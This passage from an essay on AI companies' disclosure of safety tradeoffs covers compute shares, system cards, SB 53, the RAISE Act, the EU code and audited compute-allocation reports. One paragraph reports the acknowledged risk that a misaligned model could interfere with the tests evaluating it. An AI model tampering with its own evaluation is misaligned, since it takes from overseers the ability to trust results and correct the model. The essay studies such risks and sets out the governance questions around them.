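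The 6 percent figure may have surprised readers who took Amodei's "substantial fraction" of the company's efforts to mean a third or a half. But efforts include staff and public advocacy as well as computing power, and much safety research depends more on thought than on chips. The figure also covers only one week in July, which may have been unusual. Still, Anthropic published a figure less flattering than its chief executive's phrase, and based it on computing power that safety researchers had used. OpenAI never did that for the 20 percent it pledged to Superalignment.

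Anthropic said it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows," according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). It also plans to let outside evaluators work within the company to check its measurements of the speed of AI development.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A reader looking for tradeoffs in a model's system card would want to know how much safety training reduced the model's abilities, how often the model refuses harmless requests, how long testing took, how much computing power went to safety, and whether the company released the model with a concern unresolved. The table covers these questions for three system cards and the same companies' safety frameworks.

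| Document | Ability lost to safety training | Over-refusal | Testing time | Safety computing | Release despite an unresolved concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 card (February 2026) | No | Yes, a rate | No total | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card (August 2025) | No | Only within helpfulness | Hours worked by outside testers | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro card and safety report (November 2025) | No | Change from previous model | No total | No | Partly |
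| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No | No | No | No | Risk Report must justify the risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No | No | No | No | Leaders may reject advice on safeguards |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No | No | No | No | Internal body decides |

The three frameworks have mostly empty rows because they are rules for future decisions, so readers shouldn't expect test results in them. They could include a minimum testing period or a minimum share of computing power for safety, but none of them includes either.

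The companies are most open about unresolved concerns. Anthropic admitted that it found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking its stronger safeguards for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the level its framework treats as critical. All three companies explained why they thought release was acceptable. They didn't estimate how much a longer delay would have lowered the risk or what they would have lost by waiting, so readers can't see the decision as a tradeoff.

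Companies report over-refusal less consistently. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave only the change from the previous model, so readers can't tell whether it wrongly refuses one harmless request in a hundred or one in five. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3, which could be true even if it refused more often on one subject and gave better answers on others.

Anthropic mentioned in passing that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests, but didn't say how much time the staff had or who had set the deadline.

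Companies could fill the first column more easily than the others. To find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, Anthropic and OpenAI also test versions trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. These versions are close to the second copy needed to measure the alignment tax properly. The companies could run the same mathematics and coding tests on both versions and publish both sets of scores. The comparison would be imperfect if the versions differed in other ways, such as training time, but still better than comparing a new model with last year's.

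Much of what outsiders know about these tradeoffs comes from documents other than system cards. OpenAI disclosed the computing overhead of its monitoring in a blog post, and Anthropic published the overhead and refusal rates of its filters in research papers, so a customer who read only the system cards would miss this information.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require some of this reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it regular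 summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance, but not to disclose how many people, weeks or chips it assigns to safety. A developer could comply whether it gives safety research 1 percent of its computing power or 30 percent.

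New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, and it will also require large developers to publish their safety practices, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act doesn't require developers to disclose how they allocate resources internally, either.

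The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks, and give the people responsible for managing those risks appropriate resources, which the code lists as staff, money, information and computing power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

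The code doesn't define "appropriate", and the public generally sees at most a summary of the reports. Under this wording, Leike could have complained to a regulator that Superalignment lacked chips, and OpenAI could have replied that the chips it provided were appropriate. To decide who was right, the AI Office would have needed figures for the rest of the company.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments should do more.

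### Audited reports of computing use

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a kind of report that would cover how companies allocate compute internally. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued for it, and a week later *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how it would work.

A company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which model and data it used and how long it took. Software and staff would then convert the time used on different kinds of chip into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them.

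Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it decides to slow down. The figures are percentages of the company's total computing power.

| Use | Before | After slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguard filters | 4 | 11 |
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
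| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The second row matters because a company can turn its customers' conversations into training material. Dean and Larsen add that row to capability research, bringing the capability total to 66 percent before the slowdown and 20 percent afterward. Most of the chips moved out of capability research go to serving customers, so the company could slow its next model while improving its current service.

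"Other research" accounted for 4 of the 68 percentage points that went to research, or 6 percent, about the same as Anthropic's figure for safety in July. The category can also include product development that makes no model more capable, so research devoted purely to safety received at most 4 points.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs reports on how companies use their computing power, including plans that don't mention it. For example, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. An auditor who saw only half of a company's chips couldn't rule out that the company was already using the new model on the other half. The company might also do its research with a rival's model. Auditors would therefore have to check both that the company uses the chips they can see in the way it reports and that it has no others.

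### A project with two aims

Suppose the invented company has a project that trains models to notice their own mistakes. The training makes the models better at finishing long programming tasks and less likely to delete a customer's files. The project uses 8 percent of the company's computing power. The next table shows what the company would report under three ways of counting the project.

| The project counts as | Capability research | Other research | Other research as a share of all research |
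|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Half of each | 60 | 8 | 12% |
| Safety | 56 | 12 | 18% |

The company can triple its apparent safety research by relabeling other work as safety, without reallocating any chips. If it relabeled 19 points this way, safety would get 23 of the 68 points, enough to meet the one-third minimum that Bengio and colleagues proposed.

Dean and Larsen prevent this by counting work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. The project would go in the first row. Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend the same approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that experts could apply without much disagreement, and under which restricting capability work would slow AI progress even if companies redescribed their projects to avoid the restrictions.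 They consider it much better to count a harmless project as capability work than to miss one that does advance capability.

The safest definition by those standards would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield rejected it because they want companies to have a reason to use the remaining chips for safety, and because serving outside customers spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if auditors found them too hard to apply.

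Under this definition, a company that sincerely believes safety and capability are one project would report no safety research at all if all its safety methods also made its models more useful. A cap on capability work would also force it to cut back on those methods, while a rival could continue safety research that didn't make its models more useful. The definition therefore suits a regulator who wants to limit the speed of progress, but it understates how much a company does for safety.

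A company could avoid that problem by reporting the shared work separately, as 56 percent for capability alone, 8 percent for both capability and safety, and 4 percent for other research. Readers would then know that between 8 and 12 percent went to work with some safety purpose, and a regulator could still apply its cap to the 64 percent that involved capability. Auditors would have to check a second boundary, though.

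### Objections to fuller disclosure

Companies have real secrets to protect. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share data such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Frequent reports on computing use could also help competitors. If capability research rose from 50 to 70 percent of a company's computing in two weeks, rivals could guess that it had begun training a large model. Publishing quarterly averages or delaying publication would make such guesses harder, and the auditor could still see current figures. Secrecy seems to depend partly on what other companies disclose. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December because OpenAI had published its own a month earlier.

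Daniel Tan suggested in May 2026 that companies probably have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to their secret methods for making models more capable. Disclosing the total computing power used for alignment research would let them get credit for that work without revealing it. But Dean and Larsen's definition would probably count such work as capability research, so the companies with the most hidden alignment research might get the least credit for it.

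A harder problem is that companies could game the method. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure could rent chips elsewhere or mislabel capability work. It could also hide research in jobs for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their conversations, since the log would record how much text those jobs processed but not what it was about. Dean and Larsen think that with stronger measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade them.

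If the audit could be off by 6 percent of all computing power, capability research in the example could really be 70 percent rather than 64, which is a relatively small difference. But the same error would be larger than the entire 4 percent for other research. Such an audit could confirm that a company had cut capability research from 64 percent to 19, but not that safety research got any computing power.

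To check the smaller categories, Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random with odds proportional to the computing power each project used. If the draws are independent, a project that used 10 percent of the computing power outside capability research would have a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, and one that used 1 percent would have a 26 percent chance. Readers could then judge whether the larger projects looked like safety research or like other work the company had relabeled.

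Accurate totals can also mislead. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You writes that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If 4 percent of that quarter's spending went to safety research, safety would get about $400 million. Critics could then correctly say that safety gets only 4 percent, and the company could correctly say that safety research gets almost as much in a quarter as the whole company spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023. Publishing the share and the amount together would prevent either side from choosing only one.

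Totals for computing power also miss work that needs few chips. Westover and Sheffield treat such work as negligible, which makes sense when the goal is to slow capability research but would overlook a team of 50 people writing safety rules or studying theory. Companies would have to report staff figures alongside the computing figures, and these would raise the same problems of definition. Gan found that the effect of extra safety research depends on whether the chips come from customers or from capability research, so a regulator would learn less from a single safety percentage than from the full split of computing power.

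The most immediate objection to disclosure is legal. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation." After an accident, a report showing 64 percent for capability and 4 percent for other research would be obvious evidence against the company. Viscusi's mock jurors awarded larger damages against carmakers that had analyzed a tradeoff in writing. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to publish nothing.

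Dean and Larsen want companies to face legal risk if their reports are false. They suggest that companies first include the reports in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for errors. The added liability would make the reports more trustworthy, but would also give companies another reason not to volunteer them.

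A law requiring every large developer to report would weaken that reason. Jurors would see a mandatory form that they could compare with rivals' forms, instead of a memo the company had chosen to write. The company with 4 percent would still look bad next to one with 11. Legislators could also adopt a version of Viscusi's proposal and limit how plaintiffs may use honest reports, while leaving companies fully liable for false ones.
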